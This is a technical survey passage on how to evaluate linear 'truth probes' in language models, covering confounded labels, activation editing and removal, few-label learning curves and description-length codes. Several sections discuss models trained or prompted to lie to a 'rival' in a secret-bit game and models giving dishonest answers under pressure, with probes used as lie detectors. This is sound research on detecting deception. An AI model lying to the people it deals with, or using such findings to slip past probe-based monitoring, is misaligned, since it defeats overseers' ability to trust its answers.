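Even a probe that reads a strong, basic feature may be reading the wrong one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026) studies a game in which a system prompt gives a language model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

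| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A "truth probe" trained only on these conversations therefore has the same weights as a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on them.

No capacity control can distinguish two properties that agree on the label of every example. Selectivity, the advantage of an MLP, the number of labels needed and the codelength all depend only on the activations and the labels, so each is the same for both properties.

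The properties come apart only on rival trials, where one label is the reverse of the other. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for truth it ranks wrongly for the prescribed answer, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that reward training had taught to lie to rivals every time, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A researcher who took it for a truth probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But a linear probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable. (That probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole difference.)

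The ally-trained probe does not always follow the prescribed answer. The probe's AUROC for truth was 0.969 on a Mistral model that gave rivals the same answer every time. Under one prompt with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind therefore cannot show which property a probe has picked up.

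Training on both kinds of trial separated truth from the prescribed answer, but truth still coincided with a number written in the prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore includes a harder version, where the model must compare two quantities to work out the bit. Probes trained on the original game turned out to have learned something narrower than the truth about the bit. When applied to the harder version without retraining, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one Gemma model, though new probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

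In ordinary truth datasets, truth also coincides with other properties. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements do not separate truth from common belief. Including popular misconceptions would separate the two. To separate truth from what a model is supposed to say, researchers need labelled examples of the model saying something false, which may not exist if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

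### Editing along a truth direction

A probe may read information that the network does not use, so testing for use requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark used the same kind of prompt as in their Chicago experiment, but with statements about Spanish words. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false final statement and subtracted it at the end of a true one. They scaled each direction so that adding it moved the probe's output from its average for false statements to its average for true ones.

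Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For edits to false statements, the normalised effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the edit changed nothing, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true, as confidently as it did true ones. For true statements, the calculation is reversed. The table gives the effects for LLaMA-2-13B.

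| Probe trained on | False to true: logistic regression | False to true: mass-mean | True to false: logistic regression | True to false: mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| cities and neg_cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| larger_than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| likely | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

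In the first four rows, the two kinds of probe had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, but the mass-mean edits had two to six times the effect. The differences were smaller in LLaMA-2-70B. Across both models, mass-mean directions did best in 7 of 8 conditions.

A direction that is good for reading truth need not be good for changing it. Suppose truth moves the activation along $(1,0)$ and an unrelated feature moves it along $(1,1)$. To ignore the unrelated feature, a probe should read along $(1,-1)$. Scaled as in the experiment, the edit is $(0.5,-0.5)$, which equals the truth vector minus half of the other feature's vector. This edit changes the probe's output as much as adding the truth vector would, but it also changes the other feature, and a later layer that reads only the first coordinate receives half of the intended change. The mass-mean edit would be $(1,0)$. Logistic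 regression is more likely to choose a direction like $(1,-1)$.

A large effect doesn't establish that a direction represents truth either. The `likely` dataset in the last row contains no factual statements, only text that ends in a probable or an improbable word. Probes trained on it do worse than chance at detecting truth on some datasets, yet its mass-mean direction moved the 13B model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the direction has this effect because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements. If so, correlated labels affect causal tests as well. Repeating the edits on the negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is $-0.89$, would help separate the effects of truth and probability.

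In the secret-bit game, the probe from mixed training read truth better than the ally-trained probe, but adding its direction had less effect on the answers of a Gemma model that followed an instruction to deceive rivals. When the bit was 1, adding various amounts of the mixed-training direction varied the rate of truthful answers from 37% to 52%, while the ally-trained direction varied it from 16% to 93%. These edits pushed every trial the same way, so they may only have made the model favour one answer, and they don't show that it was using the true bit.

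### Removing a truth direction

A researcher can also delete a probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. *Refit the Probe* shows why this does not test whether the network needs the information the probe reads. Suppose an activation stores a label twice, as $(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0,y)$, from which a new probe can read the label perfectly. Performance collapses if later layers use the first copy, but does not change if they use the second. Neither result shows how the network would perform without the label, because the activation still contains it.

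The paper studied small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones. After it removed one direction, newly trained probes recovered the original accuracy, for example 0.988 compared with 0.987 before. It then kept removing directions one at a time, retraining the probe each time, until no probe did better than chance or it had removed 100 directions, the limit. On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

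One network was an exception. Removing 23 directions from its activations at that layer reduced a new probe to chance, but the network performed as well as before. The network therefore did not need the answer that a probe could originally read from that layer.

These figures may not carry over to truth in large language models, which have many more dimensions in which to store copies. But for a label with only two values, deleting the mass-mean direction $\mu_+-\mu_-$ makes the average true and false activations identical. Because the logistic loss is convex, no linear probe can then have a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. In the example, the mass-mean direction is $(1,1)$, and deleting it removes both copies.

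This guarantee covers only linear probes, and only on the kind of statements used to compute the averages. A researcher who deletes the direction computed from the cities statements would still have to train new probes on negations and on other topics before concluding anything from the model's behavior after the deletion.

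## Sample efficiency: what learning from few labels shows

Part of a probe's accuracy may come from its training labels, either because it memorised them or because it learned from them how to work out the answer. Training on fewer labels limits both. If a probe trained on 20 labelled statements can classify hundreds of new ones correctly, most of the information it needed must have come from somewhere other than the labels.

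### How much the labels can supply

There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ statements true or false. If the statements and the training procedure are fixed, each labeling leads to one probe, so the labels select one of at most $2^n$ probes, or about a million for twenty labels. In this sense the labels carry at most $n$ bits.

A million probes can give only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of answers to a test. If coin flips decided the correct answers to the 478 held-out cities statements, the chance that even one of the probes would get 90% of them right would be less than one in $10^{70}$. A probe that does so with the real labels must be using some regularity that connects activations with truth values, though the regularity may be only a correlate of truth.

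Random labels for 748 cities contain 748 bits, so no probe can learn them all from 20 labels. Learning to compute the answer is also harder with so few labels. If an MLP compares countries using one hidden unit for each, 20 statements name at most 20 countries, and their labels give no information about how to set the units for the rest. The MLP could still succeed if the network encoded countries so that one rule covered them all.

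The argument limits only how much information a probe gets from the labels. A probe with the comparison built into its design would need no labels to learn it, so the argument is most convincing for simple probes whose form the researcher chose in advance. Labels used for other decisions also count. For example, picking the best of 32 layers on a validation set can add at most 5 bits, because $2^5 = 32$.

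### The learning curve

A learning curve plots a probe's performance on new statements against the number of training labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, define it through the expected loss

$$L(n) = \mathbb{E}_{D_n}\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,y)}\big[-\log p_{D_n}(y\mid h)\big],$$

where $D_n$ is a random training set of size $n$ and $p_{D_n}$ is the probe trained on it. They propose choosing an acceptable loss $\varepsilon$ and reporting the smallest $n$ that reaches it. (The online code, one way to measure codelength, adds up the losses along the same curve.)

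They prefer this to a score at one training size because the ranking of two representations can reverse as $n$ grows. In their example, one representation is a copy of the correct label with 10% of the copies wrong at random. The other is a string of $d$ random bits, and the correct label depends on whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of the positions is odd. The noisy copy gives 90% accuracy however many labels there are. The bit string gives little better than chance until the training set contains about $d$ independent examples, which are enough to identify the subset and classify everything correctly.

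The delay follows from the $n$-bit argument, because there are $2^d$ possible subsets and identifying the right one takes $d$ bits, which only the labels can supply. The bit string is like an activation that contains everything needed to compute truth but not the result, while the noisy copy is like an activation that contains a readable correlate of truth. A comparison at small $n$ would favour the correlate.

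### A worked example with Gaussian activations

A simple model shows what else affects the curve. Suppose the activations of true statements are centred on a point $m$ and those of false ones on $-m$, with independent normal noise of variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions. A mass-mean probe trained on $n$ statements, half of them true, has a direction $\theta$ with

$$\tfrac12\theta = m + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, I/n).$$

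Each dimension contributes an estimation error with variance $1/n$, so the squared length of the error is about $d/n$. A new true statement has an average score of about $\lVert m\rVert^2$ along $\tfrac12\theta$, and the noise in its activation gives that score a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\lVert m\rVert^2+d/n}$. With the cut-off at zero, the probe's accuracy is therefore

$$A(n) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert m\rVert^2 + d/n}}\right),$$

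where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for a clear truth feature in many dimensions, the same feature in few dimensions, and a faint feature in few dimensions.

| Labels | $\lVert m\rVert=3$, $d=5{,}120$ | $\lVert m\rVert=3$, $d=50$ | $\lVert m\rVert=1$, $d=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 99.2% | 66% |
| 50 | 80% | 99.8% | 76% |
| 500 | 98% | 99.9% | 83% |
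| No limit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 84% |

With 10 labels, the first and last columns are nearly the same, although one feature can be decoded almost perfectly and the other can't. A low score from few labels therefore doesn't show that truth is absent or faint. Sample efficiency measures both whether a feature is present in the activations and how strongly it stands out from everything else in them.

Noise is unlikely to be equal in all directions. If $\Sigma$ is its covariance, the formula becomes

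$$A(n) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\sqrt{m^\top\Sigma m + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n}}\right).$$

Because the trace contains squared variances, a few directions with very high variance can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. If 100 of the 5,120 directions in the first column had a variance of 10 and truth lay outside them, accuracy would fall from 80% to 70% with 50 labels and from 98% to 93% with 500. Truth would be as decodable as before, but prominent features unrelated to it, such as the topic or the last word, would make its direction harder to find.

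For the same reason, fewer dimensions do not always help. Reducing $d$ in the table removes noise, but if the total noise variance stayed at 5,120 and was concentrated in 50 directions, accuracy with 50 labels would be only about 53%. This agrees with a theory by Sorscher and others, described in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, in which higher dimensionality lowers few-shot classification error. In image classification, *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) uses effective rank, a measure of how many directions the representation occupies, to predict when further labels will stop helping. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.787 for gains of more than one percentage point.

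Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, projected activations from three language models onto probe directions and found that the scores within each class were mostly close to normal, which supports the use of $\Phi$. They also used the similarity between two probe directions to predict how well a truth probe for Llama-3.3-70B would transfer. The $R^2$ was 0.98 when they took the covariance into account, but 0.44 when they treated all dimensions alike. Equal noise in every direction is therefore a poor assumption, so the percentages in the table are only illustrative.

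They also convert the model's accuracies into AUROCs. An accuracy of $\Phi(x)$ corresponds to an AUROC of $\Phi(\sqrt2\,x)$, which gives 0.71, 0.89 and 0.998 for the three training sizes in the first column.

### Honesty and spam probes with 1 to 10 positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied the case where a researcher has many examples of normal behavior but has caught a model misbehaving only a few times. They compared probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with probes trained on the same few positives and all the available negatives, and tested every probe on a balanced set.

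Their honesty experiment used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and MASK, a benchmark in which a model first answers a neutral question and then faces pressure to give a different answer. They kept only questions the model had answered correctly without pressure. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using 340 negatives instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.055 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was 0.007.

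The Gaussian model predicts this pattern. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples, the error term $1/n$ becomes $\tfrac14(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)$, so adding negatives to a balanced set can at most halve it. For the clear feature in 5,120 dimensions with 5 positives, increasing the negatives from 5 to 340 raises AUROC from 0.71 to 0.78, about as much as doubling both classes to 10. With 50 positives, the corresponding increase is from 0.95 to 0.98.

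The extra negatives add little to what the probe can learn from the labels alone. If a researcher knows that 3 of 343 examples are positive, the labels only identify which three, and there are about 6.7 million possibilities. The labels therefore carry about 23 bits of information, far fewer than the maximum of 343 bits for that many binary labels.

If an honesty probe trained this way performed well, that would be evidence that the activations clearly distinguish the two classes of answers, but the difference may not be honesty. A dishonest answer in the filtered data contradicts something the model had answered correctly, so it is also false, and it may also show signs of giving in to pressure. If the few positive examples all share these properties, they cannot show which one the probe detects.

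Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam emails using Gemma-2-9B. With 1 to 10 spam examples, training on 1,750 non-spam examples raised AUROC by 0.045 over training on equal numbers of each. The benefit barely carried over to text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the real examples, but adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse. The generated emails weaken the $n$-bit argument, because they can carry GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of spam into the probe.

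Probes on larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positive spam examples, though the trend had exceptions. Larger models have more dimensions, which alone would slow learning in the simple version of the Gaussian model. If the trend is real, spam must stand out more from the noise in the larger models. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not repeat the comparison for honesty.

### Scarce labels and wrong labels

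Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 classification tasks with 2 to 1,024 examples, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. They expected sparse autoencoder features to help when labels were scarce. The $n$-bit argument makes this reasonable, because if one of an autoencoder's 131,072 features matched the label, finding it would take only 17 bits, whereas a linear probe on the raw activation has to set thousands of weights.

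But adding probes on these features to a set of ordinary methods did not improve average performance at any training size. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, but many labels had no feature that matched them so well, and logistic regression on the activations was already hard to beat. The number of weights in a probe is therefore a poor guide to how many labelled examples it needs.

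In another experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels at random and tested the probes on correct labels. In an earlier post about the project, Subhash and Josh also tested the probes on labels with the same share of errors as the training set. The probes did better on the correct labels, so they had learned the underlying rule despite the errors. Subhash and Josh concluded that autoencoder features made probes more robust to wrong labels, but Kantamneni and colleagues later found no advantage on average.

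In the Gaussian model, wrong labels are equivalent to fewer labels. If a share $f$ of them is flipped, each class mean shrinks by a factor of $1-2f$ while the noise stays about the same. The probe then performs as if it had

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-2f)^2$$

correct labels. With 30% of 1,024 labels flipped, this is 164, and accuracy for the clear feature in 5,120 dimensions falls only from 99% to 92%. With 40% flipped it is 41, and accuracy is 78%.

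Flipping labels also limits what a probe can gain from memorising. If 30% of the labels were wrong, a probe that had only memorised one label for each claim would be right about 70% of the time on reworded versions of those claims. If the probe does much better than that on the correct labels, it must be using something the claims have in common. This test works only if the errors are random. If the labels are wrong whenever a statement contradicts a popular myth, the probe may learn to detect popular belief rather than truth.

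### Learning curves for truth

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained linear probes on correct and incorrect answers from up to 41 datasets and tested them on eight datasets from other kinds of task, including summarization. On LLaMA2-7b-chat, accuracy was about 70%. Training on 10 examples per dataset gave about the same accuracy as training on 800, but adding more kinds of training task generally improved accuracy.

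They suggest that the probes needed so few examples because the probes were linear, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The training set had 410 examples, ten from each of 41 datasets, and the probes could have more than 5,000 inputs. If the activations are in general position, a linear probe that size can fit any labeling of 410 examples, so linearity alone does not make one labeling easier to learn than another. The activations must have made it easy to generalize from the correct labels to new tasks.

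The probe also relied on information from outside the 410 examples. Liu and colleagues used separate validation sets of 100 examples per dataset to choose the attention heads that supplied its inputs. Choosing one of 1,024 heads for each dataset can add 10 bits per dataset, as many as the 10 training labels. The researchers also used GPT-4 to write the false answers for many datasets. If machine-written answers had a recognisable style, a probe could learn it from a few labels and apply it to other tasks.

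The probes did little better on new tasks with about 80 times as many labels from the same datasets, so a shortage of labels was not what kept them at 70%. The model's knowledge also limits a truth probe. Using up to 1,024 examples, Kantamneni and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.885 on answers about everyday physical tasks but only 0.695 on another common-sense dataset. A curve that levels off early at a low score could mean that the model does not know many of the answers.

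Linear probes can learn a related label, whether a token is faithful or hallucinated, from few examples. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) trained such probes in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. With 50 examples of each kind, AUROC on new images was 0.936, within 3.3 points of the result with all the training data. With 500 of each kind, the gap was 1.3 points.

Averages can hide large differences between training sets. *CHAIR* (2025) fitted a seven-parameter truthfulness classifier to between 1 and 20 questions from TruthfulQA, with 50 random draws for each size. With few questions, many of the classifiers improved the model's choice of answers, but a sizeable group made it much worse. A likely cause is that some features match the training labels by chance. An unrelated yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 32 chance of matching six balanced labels, exactly or in reverse,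 so about three in 100 such features would separate the training examples perfectly. With 20 labels, the expected number per 100 features is about 0.0002. A learning curve for truth should therefore show the spread over many draws.

### Cues that a probe also learns quickly

A probe can learn superficial cues from few labels as quickly as it learns truth, which weakens fast learning as evidence for truth. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. In the earlier post, autoencoder probes did particularly well on this task with little training data, and a single feature had an AUROC of about 0.80. That feature detected whether the text ended in a full stop, which was more common in the ChatGPT text. Logistic regression had picked up a similar cue, and it responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens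 of other text.

Under the Gaussian model, truth need not be easier to learn than punctuation. If a cue has a larger $\lVert m\rVert$ than truth, a mass-mean probe gives it more weight and can learn it from fewer labels. Having few labels may even make a probe more likely to rely on the cue, because the training set contains too few examples where the cue fails to predict truth.

Training the same probe on control labels answers the part of the objection that concerns memorising. Suppose each of $K$ cities has one random label, and the researcher draws $n$ training statements at random. A probe can know the labels only of cities it has seen, so its highest possible accuracy on average is about

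$$A_{\max}(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1K\right)^n.$$

With 748 cities, a probe that only memorised cities and guessed the rest would score 53% with 50 labels and 74% with 500. If a truth probe reaches 90% with 50 labels, memorisation of cities cannot be the main reason. Consistent with this, Hewitt and Liang's tagging probes became more selective with less training data. But the control curve would look the same whether or not the truth probe relied on a final full stop, because a full stop is not tied to any city.

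An untrained network is a better check for such cues because it preserves words and punctuation, so a probe should be able to learn the full-stop cue from its activations too. If the learning curves for the trained and untrained networks are close together, the probe is probably relying on the wording. Comparing whole curves can reveal more than comparing final scores. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network nearly matched the trained ones with all the labels, but fell far behind with 1% of them. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports a similar contrast for images. Linear classifiers given a few pictures of unfamiliar objects were very accurate on a trained vision network and poor on a randomly initialised one.

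Neither this check nor more labels of the same kind can expose a correlate of truth that only the trained network computes. In the secret-bit game of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, choosing between "the true bit" and "the prescribed answer" takes only one bit of information. About 350 labelled conversations with allies did not provide that information, because the two labels always agreed. One conversation with a rival could in principle have distinguished them, although a probe would need more than one to learn the difference reliably.

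## Minimum description length as a measure of how readily truth can be read

Minimum description length (MDL) summarizes a probe's learning curve as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Having a single number makes it easier to compare two probes whose learning curves cross. Voita and Titov proposed MDL for probing in 2020 because probe accuracy often differed little between real and random labels, or between trained and untrained networks.

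In their set-up, Alice has the activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible to Bob, who has only the activations. If the activations reveal truth in a simple way, a short message is enough. A researcher can calculate the length of the message from the probe's losses without sending anything. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the separate idea that language models favour correct answers because these make the training text easier to compress, and found no evidence for that mechanism.

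### From probabilities to bits

Suppose for now that Alice and Bob already share a trained probe. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, an ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on it. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and almost nothing for 0.99. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* justifies this choice: if the labels really follow the probe's probabilities, no other code has a shorter expected length. For all $n$ labels the codelength is

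$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid h_i).$$

This is the logistic loss, or cross-entropy, summed over the statements and measured in bits. An average loss of 0.2, computed with natural logarithms, is $0.2/\ln 2 \approx 0.29$ bits per label.

The natural comparison is a uniform code, which ignores the activations and uses $\log_2 K$ bits for each of $n$ labels with $K$ possible values, or 1 bit per label for true and false statements. Voita and Titov divide the uniform codelength by the probe's codelength and call the result compression, so a higher value is better. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the inverse ratio under the same name, so readers have to check which ratio a published figure reports.

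### Charging for the probe

If the probe were free, Alice could use one that had memorised every label and the message would have no length at all. The code therefore has to include the cost of the probe. In a two-part code, Alice sends the weights $\theta$ first and then the labels:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L_{\text{param}}(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i).$$

Before Alice sends the $m$ weights, she and Bob agree on a prior density $\alpha$ over the weights and a precision $\epsilon$ for each one. Sending the weights then takes $-\log_2\big(\alpha(\theta)\,\epsilon^m\big)$ bits, which is far too many for most truth probes. At 8 bits per weight, a linear probe with 4,096 weights takes 32,768 bits to send, but perfect predictions on 1,000 statements would save only 1,000 bits.

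The variational code is cheaper because it lets Alice be vague about weights that matter little. She describes a distribution $\beta$ over the weights instead of exact values, and chooses it to minimise

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)\Big].$$

The KL term measures in bits how far $\beta$ departs from the prior, and the other term is the expected code length of the labels. Alice still has to pick exact weights from $\beta$, but that choice is arbitrary, so she can use it to carry other data. The formula subtracts those bits from the total code length, which is known as the bits-back argument.

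For a single weight with a standard normal prior and $\beta = N(\mu, s^2)$, the KL term is

$$\frac{\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2}{2\ln 2}.$$

A weight left at its prior adds nothing to the code length, while one set to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.3 bits. A probe with thousands of weights can therefore have a short code if only a few of them need precise values.

### Sending the labels block by block

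The online code, also known as the prequential code, avoids sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its training procedure and its random seed. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them then train the probe on those labels, so Bob ends up with exactly the same probe as Alice. She uses its predictions to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the codelength is

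$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_i\mid h_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ are the weights after training on the first $t_j$ labels.

The probe predicts every label before training on it, so each term is a loss on new data. With blocks of a single statement, the expected codelength is the sum of the expected losses after training on zero labels, one label, two labels and so on. Whitney and colleagues point out that this sum is the area under the curve of loss against training size. With larger blocks, a staircase that usually lies above the curve replaces it, because the probe does not improve while Alice encodes a block. If a probe learns quickly, its loss curve drops early and its code is short.

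The online codelength still implicitly includes the length of the probe's description. Voita and Titov estimate that length by subtracting the loss of the probe trained on all the labels from the online codelength. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the learning curve and the level where the curve flattens out.

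### Real and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for the real tags first, then for the random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
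| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy on real and random tags differs by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits under either code. The training text has about 950,000 words, so the online code uses about 0.10 bits per word for real tags and 0.56 for random ones, compared with about 5.5 for a uniform code. The MLP can learn the random tags, but it needs many more labels to do so, and the codelength includes its losses while it learns.

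The difference is clearest at layer 0, where the MLP is more accurate on the random tags, yet their code is much longer. The random tags' codes also get longer from layer to layer, as the accuracy on them falls.

In the variational version, training also removes units that the probe doesn't need, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable probe size by hand. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 units in its first hidden layer and 35 in its second, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260.

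Voita and Titov also repeated the experiment with ten probe designs. They counted eight in which accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly at layer 0, while the codelength for the real tags was always shorter. Changing the random seed also affected codelength less than accuracy. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the codelengths for the two layers stayed well apart.

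They then compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random matrices in the layers above. The table gives the trained network's result first.

| Task | Layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Types of phrase | 1 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
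| Coreference | 1 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 |
| Coreference | 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

Coreference, whether two expressions refer to the same thing, is the task most similar in form to truth because it has only two labels. At layer 2, the random network's variational code is slightly shorter than the trained network's, but its online code is clearly longer. Voita and Titov's conclusion that the two methods agree is therefore a little too strong. They acknowledge that *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found variational codes much worse than online ones on images. For truth, the online code seems the safer choice, and it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

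### An illustrative code for 1,000 statements

The losses in this example are invented. Alice has 1,000 statements, half of them true, and sends their labels in four blocks.

| Statements | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 11–50 | 10 | 0.6 | 24 |
| 51–200 | 50 | 0.25 | 37.5 |
| 201–1,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Total | | | 151.5 |

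Guessing would take 1,000 bits, so the compression is 6.6. If the probe were equally confident about every statement and right as often as its confidence implied, losses of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1 bits would correspond to accuracies of about 85%, 96% and 99%.

Suppose a second probe learns nothing from the first 10 labels and little from the next 40, so its losses are 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.1 bits per label. After 200 labels it does as well as the first probe, so a test at that point would not distinguish them. But its code takes 235 bits, because it needed more labels to find the rule.

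Shuffled labels would cost about 1,000 bits or more. If coin flips decide the labels and the probe gives "true" a probability of $p$, the expected cost of the next label is

$$\tfrac12\big(-\log_2 p - \log_2(1-p)\big) \ge 1,$$

with equality only at $p = 0.5$. Any confidence is wasted. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit a few hundred shuffled labels perfectly and then make confident predictions about the next block. At a confidence of 0.9, each new label costs 1.74 bits on average. (Shuffling an exactly balanced set allows a tiny saving, because knowing that there are 500 labels of each kind is worth about 5 bits.)

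*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) probes a time-series model and draws a random label for each example. According to the paper, a selective probe should need at least the uniform codelength for these labels. But no probe can compress such labels except by luck, so needing that codelength is not evidence of selectivity.

Any code gives each of the $2^n$ possible labelings a probability, and those probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most $2^{n-k}$ labelings can have a code of $n-k$ bits or fewer. If coin flips decide the labels, the chance of saving $k$ bits or more is therefore at most $2^{-k}$. The chance of saving 20 bits by luck is less than one in a million, and the example saves 848.5 bits. An online code thus provides a significance test without retraining on shuffled labels.

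A control task that gives each city one random label behaves differently because the labels recur. With 748 cities and four statements about each, a perfect memoriser would need 1 bit for each city's first statement and nothing for the others, or 748 bits for 2,992 statements. No code can do better on average. If the truth probe's loss stayed at 0.1 bits, it would need only about 351 bits for the same number of statements. The length of the control code measures how readily the probe memorises cities, so it is useful to compare it with the length of the code for the true labels.

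The loss on new statements is better than the final training loss for splitting the 151.5 bits into a part for the labels and a part for the model. At 0.1 bits per new statement, the 1,000 labels account for 100 bits and learning the rule accounts for the other 51.5. With fewer statements than dimensions, an unregularized linear probe can fit all 1,000 labels, real or random, so its final training loss is close to zero, and using that loss would assign the whole code to the model.

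### When a short code supports a linear truth signal

Codelengths are evidence for a linear truth signal when a linear probe gives a short code for the truth labels, an MLP probe's code is not much shorter, and control labels and untrained networks both give long codes. Illustrative codelengths for 1,000 statements show how the results would differ under other explanations.

| What the activations contain | Linear probe | MLP probe | Linear probe, untrained network |
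|---|---|---|---|
| A direction for truth, or for a learned correlate of it | 150 | 160 | 1,000 |
| The city's country and the stated country, not yet compared | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| A cue in the wording | 150 | 160 | 170 |

In the middle row, a linear probe needs at least 1 bit per label, while the MLP predicts well once it has used some of the labels to learn to compare countries. In the top row, the MLP's code is slightly longer than the linear probe's because the MLP has more weights to learn.

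If the MLP's code is 10 bits shorter than the linear probe's, the MLP gave the full set of labels about 1,000 times as much probability. That would be strong evidence that the MLP predicts better, but over 1,000 statements the advantage is only 0.01 bits per statement. A researcher asking whether truth is mostly linear should therefore look at the difference per label as well as the total.

No published study appears to have reported codelengths for true and false statements. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used description length for a related problem, measuring how well explanations of a model's answer reveal whether the answer came from the supplied text or from memory.

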